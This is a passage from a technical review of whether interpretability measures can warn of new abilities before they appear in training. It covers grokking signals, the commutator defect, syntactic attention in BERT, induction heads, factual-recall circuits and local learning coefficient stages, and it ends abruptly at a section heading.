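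Even though the mechanism is known, the measures don't predict when test accuracy will jump. Memorisation took about 1,400 epochs in all five seeds, but the timing of circuit formation and clean-up varied. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a threshold for predicting the jump in advance. A developer watching the restricted loss fall would know that the ability was coming, but not whether it would take another 500 or 5,000 steps.

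### Signals that don't need the mechanism

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for signs of grokking in the training loss, which anyone can compute during a first run. They noticed that the loss oscillated early in runs that later generalised. To measure this, they removed the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and added up the energy of the remaining oscillations. On modular addition with P = 97, they mapped this energy across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, and the result looked similar to a map of accuracy on unseen pairs at step 10,000. One of their runs generalised at about step 7,000, so a signal from the first 400 steps would have come about 6,600 steps earlier.

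But a resemblance between two maps isn't yet enough for an alarm rule, because it gives no threshold and no rate of misses or false alarms. It also concerns which settings lead to generalisation, not when generalisation will happen. Notsawo and colleagues mainly wanted to save computing time by stopping runs that would never generalise. They found that high learning rates increased the oscillations without producing grokking. They connect the oscillations to "slingshots", cycles in which training becomes unstable and settles again, but Nanda and colleagues saw many one-layer networks grok without slingshots.

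Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, set an alarm rule and tested it on new runs. At each step, they recorded the log-probability the model gave the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples, and summarised the spread of these values with 19 percentiles. Within each short window of training, they fitted a simple linear rule for how the percentiles move from one step to the next. The residual is this linear rule's error in reproducing the window, and they took a large residual as a sign of a transition. The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

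Wang and colleagues' test set had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. The rule caught 4 of the 5, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 others. A looser rule caught all 5 but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12. A stricter one cut the false alarms to 3 but caught only 2 of the 5. On another group of seeds, the original rule caught none of the grokking runs and raised no false alarms, which suggests that the threshold doesn't carry over even between runs of the same experiment. They present the residual as a way to pick out windows for closer inspection and explicitly not as a universal early-warning signal. It also needs a set of correct answers, which don't exist for deceptiveness.

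### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, makes a bolder claim for a different quantity. Take two small batches of training data, A and B, and two copies of the model. One copy takes a gradient step on A and then a step on B, and the other takes the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients were the same everywhere, both copies would end up in the same place. The commutator defect measures how far apart they end up:

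D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and η is the step size.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter u, batch A has loss u², and batch B has loss 3(u − 1)². If u starts at 2 with η = 0.01, the gradients are 4 for A and 6 for B. Training on A first moves u to 1.96, and then training on B moves it to 1.9024. In the opposite order, u moves to 1.94 and then to 1.9012. The end points differ by 0.0012, and the product of the two first-step lengths is 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024, so D is 0.0012 / 0.0024 = 0.5.

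For small steps, D is approximately the length of H_B g_A − H_A g_B divided by the lengths of the two gradients, where H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives. D therefore reflects curvature, but it can be measured without computing those matrices, using four forward and backward passes through the model. Xu takes the median of five measurements every 100 to 500 steps and raises the alarm when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

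One of Xu's two tasks was SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained 13 models with about 1.5 million parameters each, at five learning rates, on 2,048 examples. Twelve grokked, which Xu defined as at least 98 per cent accuracy on unseen commands in three evaluations in a row. In 11 of the 12 the alarm came first, with a lead between 800 and 112,000 steps. The remaining run grokked at step 2,500 without an alarm, so it was a miss. Xu fitted a law to the 11 leads:

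lead time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18.

The fit is close (R² = 0.990). Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that the warning improves as training gets slower. Xu found a similar pattern, with an exponent of 1.13, in the other task, which involves tracking the depth of nested brackets.

The law is less informative than it looks. Lead time is grokking time minus alarm time. In the 11 runs, alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. If the alarm had gone off at step 1,500 in every run, regardless of what was happening inside the model, a run that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 500 steps, and one that grokked at step 100,000 would have a lead of 98,500. The lead would grow proportionally faster than the grokking time, so the fitted exponent would still exceed 1. The law also can't hold for slow runs. It gives a lead of about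 139,000 steps for the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, and this would put the alarm before training began.

A developer also could not use the law to predict when grokking will happen, because the grokking time is one of its inputs. At one learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500 in two runs with different seeds, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

The size of the lead also depends on how strictly one defines the event. In one bracket run, the alarm came at step 200 and the model met the 98 per cent criterion at step 2,900, a lead of 2,700 steps. In a separate analysis of the same seed and learning rate, Xu counted the first evaluation at 95 per cent, which came at step 600 and would cut the lead to 400 steps. A developer worried about the ability would probably have noticed it by step 600.

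An alarm's long lead time means little unless we also know its false-alarm rate. For example, an alarm set to go off when training accuracy reached 100 per cent would have given thousands of epochs of warning in Nanda and colleagues' main run. But it would also have gone off in their run without weight decay, which memorised the data and never generalised.

Xu did train models that never grokked, including six controls without weight decay, and reports no false positives among them. However, this count refers to whether the controls grokked, and none did. It leaves open whether the defect crossed the alarm threshold in any of them. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, enough to meet the tenfold part of the rule. The results for individual SCAN runs also leave out the one that didn't grok. So the evidence for the defect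 includes one miss in 12 on SCAN but no usable false-alarm rate. (In the separate grokking benchmark by Howe, which did score false alarms, a signal that needed no labels had a validated lead of 34,200 steps and then failed on fresh runs.)

Xu's interventions are more persuasive. On the bracket task, a one-time push to the weights that increased the defect cut the grokking time roughly in half. Suppressing the related part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But the same push stopped the SCAN model from grokking within its training budget, and increasing the defect had no effect in modular arithmetic. These results suggest that the geometry is involved in grokking, but they don't show that a rise in the defect reliably predicts it.

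### From grokking to language models

The long delay before test accuracy rises, which makes grokking attractive for early warning, depends on unusual training conditions. Nanda and colleagues got grokking when they trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the input pairs. With 60 per cent or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10 or 20 per cent it hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or another suitable regulariser, it never generalised. In the main run, the network had seen each training pair about 10,000 times by the time test accuracy rose. Xu's bracket models were trained on only 50 sequences.

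Most language-model pretraining is very different, with vast datasets, usually much weaker weight decay, and few passes over most of the text. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen conceptually similar behaviour in general-purpose language models, but that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. So neither the 8,000-epoch interval nor Xu's fitted law is a guide to how much warning a developer of a large model would get.

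In grokking, test accuracy stays low partly because memorised answers hide a circuit that already works. Memorisation is much less likely to hide a circuit in a model that rarely sees the same example twice, so a new ability should show up in the model's outputs sooner after the circuit forms, leaving less time for a warning. A longer delay is more plausible when a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset for many epochs, because those conditions are closer to the ones that produce grokking.

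Nanda and colleagues tested part of this by training small transformers on a constant supply of new examples. On five-digit addition, training and test loss fell together, though in separate drops as the model learned each digit of the answer. When they restricted the model to 700 examples, the gap between training and test performance returned. They found the same contrast in a two-layer model trained to continue repeated sequences. With fresh data, the loss dropped sharply as induction heads formed, but with only 512 examples the model grokked.

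Abrupt learning therefore doesn't require grokking. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it happens because the parts of a circuit depend on each other. Early on, improving one part barely lowers the loss because the others are still too rough to make use of it. As they all improve, further improvements to each part lower the loss more, and learning speeds up. If this is right, partial structure exists before the loss drops even in ordinary training, but it may be hard to detect because it has so little effect on the model's predictions at that stage.

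## Grammar, copying and factual recall: circuits that formed before the ability

In language models trained without the heavy repetition that produces grokking, any gap between when a circuit forms and when the ability it supports appears could be much shorter. Researchers have looked for such a gap in judging grammar, copying earlier text, and recalling facts. The grammar study is the most thorough.

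### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden tokens (15 per cent of the total) from the words on both sides. Researchers studying fully trained BERT models had already noticed that some attention heads link grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "ugly" to its noun, "nests", while another links "nests" to the verb "builds", whose object it is. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied polygons in a toy network.) They trained BERT models from scratch to find out when the structure appears and whether grammatical ability depends on it.

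Chen and colleagues scored the structure using 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents annotated with each word's grammatical parent, the word it modifies or depends on. They took an attention head's predicted parent for a word to be the other word with the most attention to or from it. They found the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation, then calculated the unlabeled attachment score, which is the share of words whose parent these heads predicted correctly.

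They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

For both scores, the onset is the step t at which the curve f bends upwards most sharply, that is, where

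[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. Suppose Δ is 5,000 steps and the attachment score is 10 per cent at step 15,000, 12 per cent at step 20,000 and 35 per cent at step 25,000. The bend at step 20,000 is then 23 − 2 = 21 points.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attachment score jumped as this fall began, then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy turned upwards later in the fall, so the structure came before the grammatical ability, but by less than 10,000 steps in runs the researchers followed for 300,000 steps. Both jumps remained when they replaced the two accuracy scores with continuous measures, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of sudden abilities doesn't apply here.

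However, the structure appeared no earlier than the change in the loss curve. Scores also improved abruptly at that point on most of the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which the researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint. A developer watching only the loss would have learned at about the same time that something important was changing, but the attachment score also helped explain what it was.

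A developer who used this definition of onset during a run would also lose much of the lead over BLiMP. The formula uses the score Δ steps later, so with Δ at 5,000 the developer couldn't calculate an onset at step 20,000 until step 25,000, and couldn't know it was the sharpest bend until training ended. A fixed threshold on the attachment score might detect the onset sooner, but the developer would have to choose it in advance and count its false alarms.

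Two measures that need no grammatical annotations changed in the same period. One was an approximation to the Fisher information, based on the size of the loss gradient. The other was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of the number of independent directions in which the model's internal representations vary. Intrinsic dimension fell for most of training but rose between the two onsets. A developer could have seen from these measures that the model was reorganising, but not that the change involved grammar.

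### Testing whether grammar depends on the structure

One event can come before another without causing it. The attachment score also didn't correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seed. This is weak evidence against a causal link, because the models all scored around 83 or 84 per cent on BLiMP, which left little variation to explain. But it does mean that a higher attachment score in one model than in another is not a sign of better grammar.

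Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The attention term uses the largest weight in any head, so moving the same link to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty. The table gives averages over three seeds.

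| Training condition | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Under the permanent penalty, neither the structure nor the ability showed a clear onset. This is unlikely to be because the penalty made the model worse at everything, since the rewarded model had an even higher loss but normal grammar. The result is good evidence that at least part of the ability depends on the structure or, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, on something closely tied to it. They also found that whenever they moved the onset of the structure, the onset of the ability still came after it.

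Grammatical ability depends only partly on the structure. At 300,000 steps the penalised model was still 12 points above guessing, compared with 25 for the ordinary model. More structure also brought little or no improvement in grammar, which suggests that the ability depends on the structure only up to some threshold.

These interventions are relevant to the 2023 proposal's fourth premise, that developers could prevent a dangerous structure from forming. The researchers did prevent a structure from forming, but they knew exactly what to penalise, and they had run a grammatical parser over the Wikipedia part of the training text. Under the penalty, the model instead began to rely on more distant context, and its loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, much earlier than usual. A developer who suppressed a dangerous structure would have to check that the model hadn't learned another way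 to produce the same behaviour.

The effect also depended on when the penalty was removed. Removing it at step 3,000 gave a slightly better model at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000. If the penalty lasted well beyond step 6,000, the usual jump in syntactic attention never happened. Removing the penalty while the alternative strategy was forming produced the worst models on every measure. If this holds more generally, a developer who responds to an alarm by immediately changing the training conditions may be doing so at the worst moment.

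### Induction heads arrived together with the ability

Induction heads are the best-known example of a circuit forming during training, but they provide little evidence that a circuit can give advance notice of an ability. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads formed in the same period of training in which the loss showed a bump and the models got better at using context. For large models, this period came perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

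Their in-context learning score is the gap between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the window, the gap was under 0.15 nats, so the model gave the correct token at most about 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, as a geometric average. Afterwards, the gap was 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as much probability. Over three quarters of the final gap appeared in the window.

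The score then stayed roughly constant, but the mechanism may have kept developing. The model continued to improve on the 50th token, and reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder from a lower starting point. Olsson and colleagues suggest that further mechanisms may have helped to maintain the gap.

To test whether the circuit produces the improvement, they changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends where the two match. Ordinarily, a head in an earlier layer has to add the record of A to the key at B. In the "smeared key" architecture, each head can blend neighbouring keys directly:

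new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1).

Training sets a separate s, between 0 and 1, for each head. If s is 0.5, half of the new key at B comes from A, so a later A can match it without help from another layer.

With smeared keys, one-layer models became good at using context, which they had never done before, and models with two or more layers improved earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence than the shared timing, which could also mean that models learn to combine their layers in general during the window, producing induction heads and other context-using mechanisms at once. The one-layer result shows that the improvement doesn't require combining layers, but other mechanisms might still contribute in large models.

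The intervention moved the circuit and the ability together, so it created no lead time. The large models had so few checkpoints that a short lead could have gone unnoticed. Any useful precursor would have to be part of the circuit, such as the previous-token head in the earlier layer.

A developer could also have seen the change happening from the model's outputs alone, without having thought of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens and plotted the two main directions in which these losses varied. The checkpoints' path on this plot turned sharply in the window.

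Developers may sometimes be able to predict the timing from the training set-up instead. In a simplified task with a modified transformer, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. It also proves that training in this setting stays within 19 dimensions of parameter space, and finds that only three of them account for the emergence. With a timing rule like this, a developer could know when to look for a circuit that researchers already understand.

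### A sharp jump from gradual parts

Even if a circuit and its ability appear together, the parts of the circuit might be detectable earlier. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined those parts in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. Each example showed the model two labelled handwritten characters, then a third, unlabelled character from one of the same two classes. The labels changed from example to example, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label. For a long time it chose between the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

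To separate the parts, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they held certain activations at the values a finished circuit would produce, so the network only had to learn the rest. When they supplied the matching operation, the network learned to copy labels smoothly, with no jump. When they supplied the previous-token step and the copying, it learned to match queries with keys almost as smoothly. They conclude that three parts interact to produce the jump: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching, and copying.

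In their mathematical model, the jump occurs because the strengths of the circuit's parts are multiplied rather than added. Suppose three parts have strengths a, b and c, so the circuit's output is abc, and the target is 1. If each part is at half strength, the output is only 0.125. Each part also learns slowly while the others are weak, because the benefit of improving a is proportional to bc.

A simple calculation shows how much warning this might give. If all three strengths start at 0.1 and grow by gradient descent on the squared error, they double to 0.2 after about 53 per cent of the time they take to reach 0.9, but the output is still only 0.008. After 85 per cent of that time, each strength is 0.5 and the output is 0.125. The output then climbs to 0.73 in the remaining 15 per cent. Someone who could measure the strength of a single part accurately would see progress well before the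 output improved.

This is what Nanda and colleagues suspected about abrupt learning, and the clamping experiments support it. But the smooth curves come from runs where the researchers supplied the other parts. In an ordinary run, each part grows slowly at first and then speeds up with the others, so an observer has to notice a small change in a weak signal. The observer must also know what the parts are. Singh and colleagues started from a circuit that others had already explained, and point out that it isn't clear how existing progress measures could have uncovered these three parts.

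Redundancy makes monitoring even harder. Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. When the researchers removed the strongest one, accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point, because the others together could replace it. A developer who watched or removed one head could badly underestimate how far the ability had developed.

Clamping might nonetheless help with forecasting. The number of character classes mainly affected how long the matching part took to learn, and the number of labels mainly affected how long the copying part took. Because each part learns much faster when the others are supplied, Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers could use short clamped runs to predict how a change in the data would affect a full run.

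### Recall circuits during a plateau

Factual recall is a clearer case of a circuit forming while the ability is absent. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, most with 44 million parameters, on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a university and a birthplace. For each person, the researchers held back some sentence templates for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising whole sentences.

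If a model has learned which values are common but nothing about individuals, its loss can be calculated in advance. With 100 equally likely university subjects, for example, it is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The models quickly reached this loss and stayed there for a long time before they began to learn which facts belonged to whom. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

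Earlier work on similar models had explained how the finished circuit recalls a fact. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token. The MLP blocks then look up the stored facts about that person, and attention in the final layer moves the requested fact to the position where the model predicts it.

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this attention develops during the plateau. They saved a reference model at different training steps, then trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with those of the saved model. The new models learned faster when the patterns came from later in the plateau, and had no plateau when the patterns came from after it. Attention to the person's name from the answer position also rose throughout the plateau, which suggests that the final step of the circuit was forming then. The part of the circuit that gathers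 the name had appeared within the first few hundred training steps.

Their explanation is that the model needs the circuit to learn the facts as well as to recall them. When the model gets a birthplace wrong, the training signal has to travel back to the name so that the MLP blocks can store the correction there. Before attention links the name to the birthplace, most of this signal goes to irrelevant words.

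This is a real precursor, supported by an intervention, and its lead could be as long as the plateau. But Zucchet and colleagues didn't build an alarm from it, and the replacement test requires training a second model. Measuring attention to names takes much less compute, but they describe that evidence as purely correlational. The plateau also appeared when they replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, so a flat loss at the no-knowledge level isn't enough to identify which circuit is forming.

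As soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. No separate signal preceded this hallucination. Someone could have used a signal that predicted factual recall to predict the hallucination too, but only if they already knew that the two arrive together.

The following table compares the four cases.

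| Case | Structure and ability | Lead time | Found in hindsight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar in BERT | Syntactic attention, then BLiMP accuracy | Under 10,000 steps; none over the loss | Yes, using a structure known from finished models |
| Induction heads | Match-and-copy circuit and better use of context | None visible; same window | Yes |
| Parts of an induction circuit | Three interacting parts, then correct labels | Not measured in an ordinary run | Yes, by supplying parts of a known circuit |
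| Factual recall | Attention to names, then knowledge of individuals | Up to the length of the plateau | Yes, guided by earlier work on finished models |

### How general is the order?

In each of these cases, researchers chose a structure because they already knew it mattered. A broader approach is to extract many features from a model at once and see when each one forms. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something in the text. Features are hard to follow through training because the same feature may point in a different direction at each checkpoint. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one shared set of features from the activations of several checkpoints. Researchers can then see how strongly each feature is present at each checkpoint.

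*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applies crosscoders to snapshots of language models and finds that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, with more complex ones emerging later. In its account, the model learns the statistics of the text in an early phase and features in a later one. It also connects the development of features to performance on tasks using attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a result.

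This supports the idea that structure develops in a recognisable order, generally from simple to complex, but it is much weaker support for early warning. If most features start forming at around the same point, developers can't use an alarm at that point to tell a dangerous feature from thousands of benign ones. A crosscoder trained on the whole series of checkpoints is also retrospective, because it uses later checkpoints to help define the features that researchers trace back to earlier ones. To use it during a run, a developer would have to fit it to the checkpoints available so far, and a half-formed feature might not be recognisable yet.

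A feature can also be present but have little effect on a model's output. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, studied eight checkpoints from each of seven language models. They split the activations at a layer into components, kept only some of them, and put the result back into the model. They kept a median of 73 per cent of the components when choosing them to reproduce the activations, but needed only 6.6 per cent when choosing them to preserve the model's predictions, with a drop in accuracy of 0.8 percentage points. The smaller set reproduced almost none of the variation in the activations. A monitor that tracks every structure forming inside a model may therefore mostly track structure that has little effect on what the model does.

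## Learning-coefficient stages in small transformers, compared with the loss curve

The local learning coefficient (LLC) should be less prone to this problem. It measures how the loss changes when the parameters move, so structure that has no effect on the predictions adds nothing to it. In the studies of grammar, copying and recall, researchers had to choose a circuit to look for first, but they can estimate the LLC without doing so.

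*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the LLC picks out changes that matter. It divides two training runs into stages using only the LLC curve, then looks for changes in the model that match each stage. Degeneracy is the freedom to move parameters without changing the loss, so more of it means a lower LLC. The 2024 preprint had "Drives Stagewise Development" in its title, but the published version drops "Drives". The paper leaves it to future work to show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model.

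### Two models and ten stages

The first model was a two-layer language model with no MLP blocks and about 3.4 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The second was a transformer with 51,717 parameters that learned linear regression. For each sequence, a program draws four hidden weights at random and produces up to eight examples. Each example has four input numbers and an output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. If the hidden weights are 2, −1, 0 and 3, for instance, the inputs 1, 1, 5 and 1 give an output of about 4. The hidden weights change with every sequence, so the model must infer them from the earlier examples to predict each output. This model trained for 500,000 steps.

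Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout both runs, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They drew a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. This criterion comes from the Bayesian theory, in which the posterior stays near one solution before shifting to another. They expected changes in a real network to be more gradual, but still separated by short pauses.

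The table shows the stages, with LM for the language model and LR for linear regression.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads form |
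| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form; uses context better |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change |
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Same, and many internal weights go to zero |
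| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | No significant change |

The language model's LLC was therefore above its starting value by about 26 at the first boundary, 49, 47 and 56 at the next three, and 58 at the end of training. The corresponding figures for the regression model were 21, 170, 158, 114 and 118.

The researchers matched these stages to changes in the model. For LM1, they compared the language model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs. The match was closest around step 900, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. For LM2, they zeroed the part of the network that encodes position, which now raised the loss. For LM3 and LM4, they measured how strongly each attention head attended to the previous token or to the token that an induction head should find.

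The earliest trace of the induction circuit came from another of these tests. During LM2, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the model's internal activations. Hoogland and colleagues report that this happened before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs. No LLC boundary separates this change from everything else the model learned in LM2, and the researchers could find it only because they knew which heads would end up in the circuit.

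### Would the loss curve have shown the same boundaries?

The language model's loss curve has no clear plateaus, so the rule that Hoogland and colleagues applied to the LLC would find few or no boundaries in it. A developer might still notice a change in how fast the loss was falling. The published figures allow a rough check. Dividing each change by the number of times training time doubled during the stage gives an average rate. (The first stage of each run starts at step zero, so it has no such rate.)

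| Stage | Loss per doubling of training time | LLC per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 | −0.43 | +7.9 |
| LM3 | −0.47 | −4.1 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | −0.22 | +1.1 |
| LR2 | −0.42 | +28 |
| LR3 | −0.04 | −7 |
| LR4 | −0.04 | −33 |
| LR5 | −0.05 | +6 |

In the language model, the loss fell very fast until step 900 and much more slowly afterwards. But loss usually falls fastest at the start, so a developer couldn't have inferred from the slowdown that anything in particular happened at step 900. At step 6,500, the LLC turned from rising to falling, while the loss's average rate of decline hardly changed. That rate hardly changed at step 8,500 either, but the average is misleading here because the loss curve has a noticeable bump after the LLC falls. This is presumably the bump that Olsson and colleagues saw when induction heads formed. At step 17,000, the loss began to fall about half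 as fast, so that boundary should be visible in both curves.

Someone could also have found the first two boundaries in the regression run from the loss. A model that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 4.125, of which 4 comes from the variation in the outputs and 0.125 from the noise. Someone could have calculated this number before training and noticed when the loss reached it. At step 40,000, the loss began falling about ten times more slowly. But at steps 126,000 and 320,000, the average rate barely changed, while the LLC changed a great deal.

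By this rough check, three of the eight boundaries don't show up in the loss. Examining its slope more closely might reveal more. Hoogland and colleagues plot that slope for the language model, but their main text doesn't use it to draw boundaries and compare them with those from the learning coefficient.

Stages LR3 and LR4 are the best evidence that the LLC can show changes the loss doesn't. Over these 280,000 steps, the loss fell by only 0.12, but the LLC fell by about a third of its peak value. The model was improving on typical inputs while getting worse on inputs much larger than those it usually saw in training. A developer watching only the average loss would have thought the model was slowly getting better.

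Hoogland and colleagues also found a likely reason for part of the fall in the LLC. The network's normalisation layers rescale its activations and multiply each one by a learned weight. In the layer just before the output, many of these weights went to zero, so the prediction depended on only a few dimensions. Many other parameters could then change without affecting the prediction.

Both changes are easy to measure once someone thinks of them. A test on inputs a few times larger than usual would have shown the loss of robustness, and the vanishing weights can be read directly from the checkpoint. The LLC's advantage was that it could flag this period even if no one had thought to measure either change.

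The LLC also fell between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer version of the language model, which created an extra stage boundary at step 400. The model still finished learning token pairs at step 900, as the two-layer model did. Hoogland and colleagues found no explanation for the fall and didn't investigate it closely, so nobody knows whether a developer would have been right to respond to the extra boundary.

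The three boundaries that don't appear in the loss curve each border a stage in which the LLC fell. The Bayesian theory explains these falling-LLC stages least well. In the usual account, the posterior moves to a solution that fits better and has a higher LLC. Lowering the LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but an ideal posterior would already have concentrated on the simpler solution. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of the falling-LLC stages an open problem.

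### How the settings affect the stages

When the LLC goes from rising to falling, or the reverse, its slope has to pass through zero, so the boundary is easy to place. This happens at four of the eight boundaries, at steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model. At the other four, the LLC moves in the same direction on both sides and its slope may never reach zero, so the researchers have to set a tolerance for how small the slope must be. Relaxing the tolerance in the regression run produced several more candidate boundaries. LM5 might also divide into further stages, but its LLC estimates were too noisy to tell.

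The choice between training time t and log t matters only for the second group. By the chain rule, the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so one is zero exactly when the other is. But the factor of t affects which slopes fall below a tolerance and where the slope is smallest. The spacing of checkpoints and the amount of smoothing can affect every boundary.

The sampler's pull towards the checkpoint raises a more basic question. For a model with one parameter u and loss cu², the true LLC is 1/2 whatever the steepness c. With a pull of strength γ, the formula gives

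estimate = (1/2) × 1 / (1 + γ/(2nβc)).

If the pull is negligible, the estimate is 1/2. If γ equals 2nβ, the estimate is 0.25 when c is 1 and about 0.495 when c is 100. So if the loss becomes steeper during training and the pull stays fixed, the estimated LLC can nearly double while the true LLC stays the same. Across many parameters, the same effect could produce a rise in the LLC curve or hide a fall.

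Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates with a strong pull, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a strong pull causes it. They also found similar stages in runs with other random seeds. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that all the runs share.

The smoothing poses the same problem for early warning as the definition of onset in the BERT study. The researchers fitted their curve to the whole run, but a developer would have to wait during training to see whether a pause or turn in the LLC was real. The LLC peaked about 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed, and the developer would need some of those steps to confirm the peak.

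### The LLC of one head, on one kind of data

A single LLC value for the whole model can't show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by refining the LLC in two ways and applying it to the same two-layer language model. (This is not the Wang group that tested an alarm for grokking.)

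The weight-refined LLC holds the rest of the network fixed and lets only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, vary. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two. If V(t) is the volume of settings of the chosen parameters that raise the loss on the chosen data by less than t, the refined LLC is the limit of

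−log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)]

as t shrinks to zero. For a loss of u², halving t shortens the permitted interval by a factor of √2, so the result is 1/2, as before.

To estimate this learning coefficient, the sampler moves only the chosen parameters and calculates the loss on the chosen data. The definition assumes that no nearby setting of those parameters gives a lower loss on that data, but a model trained on general text may not satisfy this when the chosen data is only code.

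Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined LLC for each of the model's 16 heads throughout training. The curves started out similar and then separated, with distinct curves for previous-token, current-token and induction heads. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape alone produced groups that matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had identified independently from attention patterns and the effects of removing heads.

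The other heads mostly helped to predict multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. This category is looser than the others because it contains every head that didn't fit elsewhere, including two involved in matching brackets. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams generally had a higher final LLC than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify a component.

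The model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher data-refined LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had partly specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they removed each head in turn and looked at the text where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, the examples contained more punctuation and special characters. This test relied on reading selected examples, but the LLC had revealed a difference between two heads that could easily be mistaken for copies of each other.

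### Evidence for an undocumented circuit

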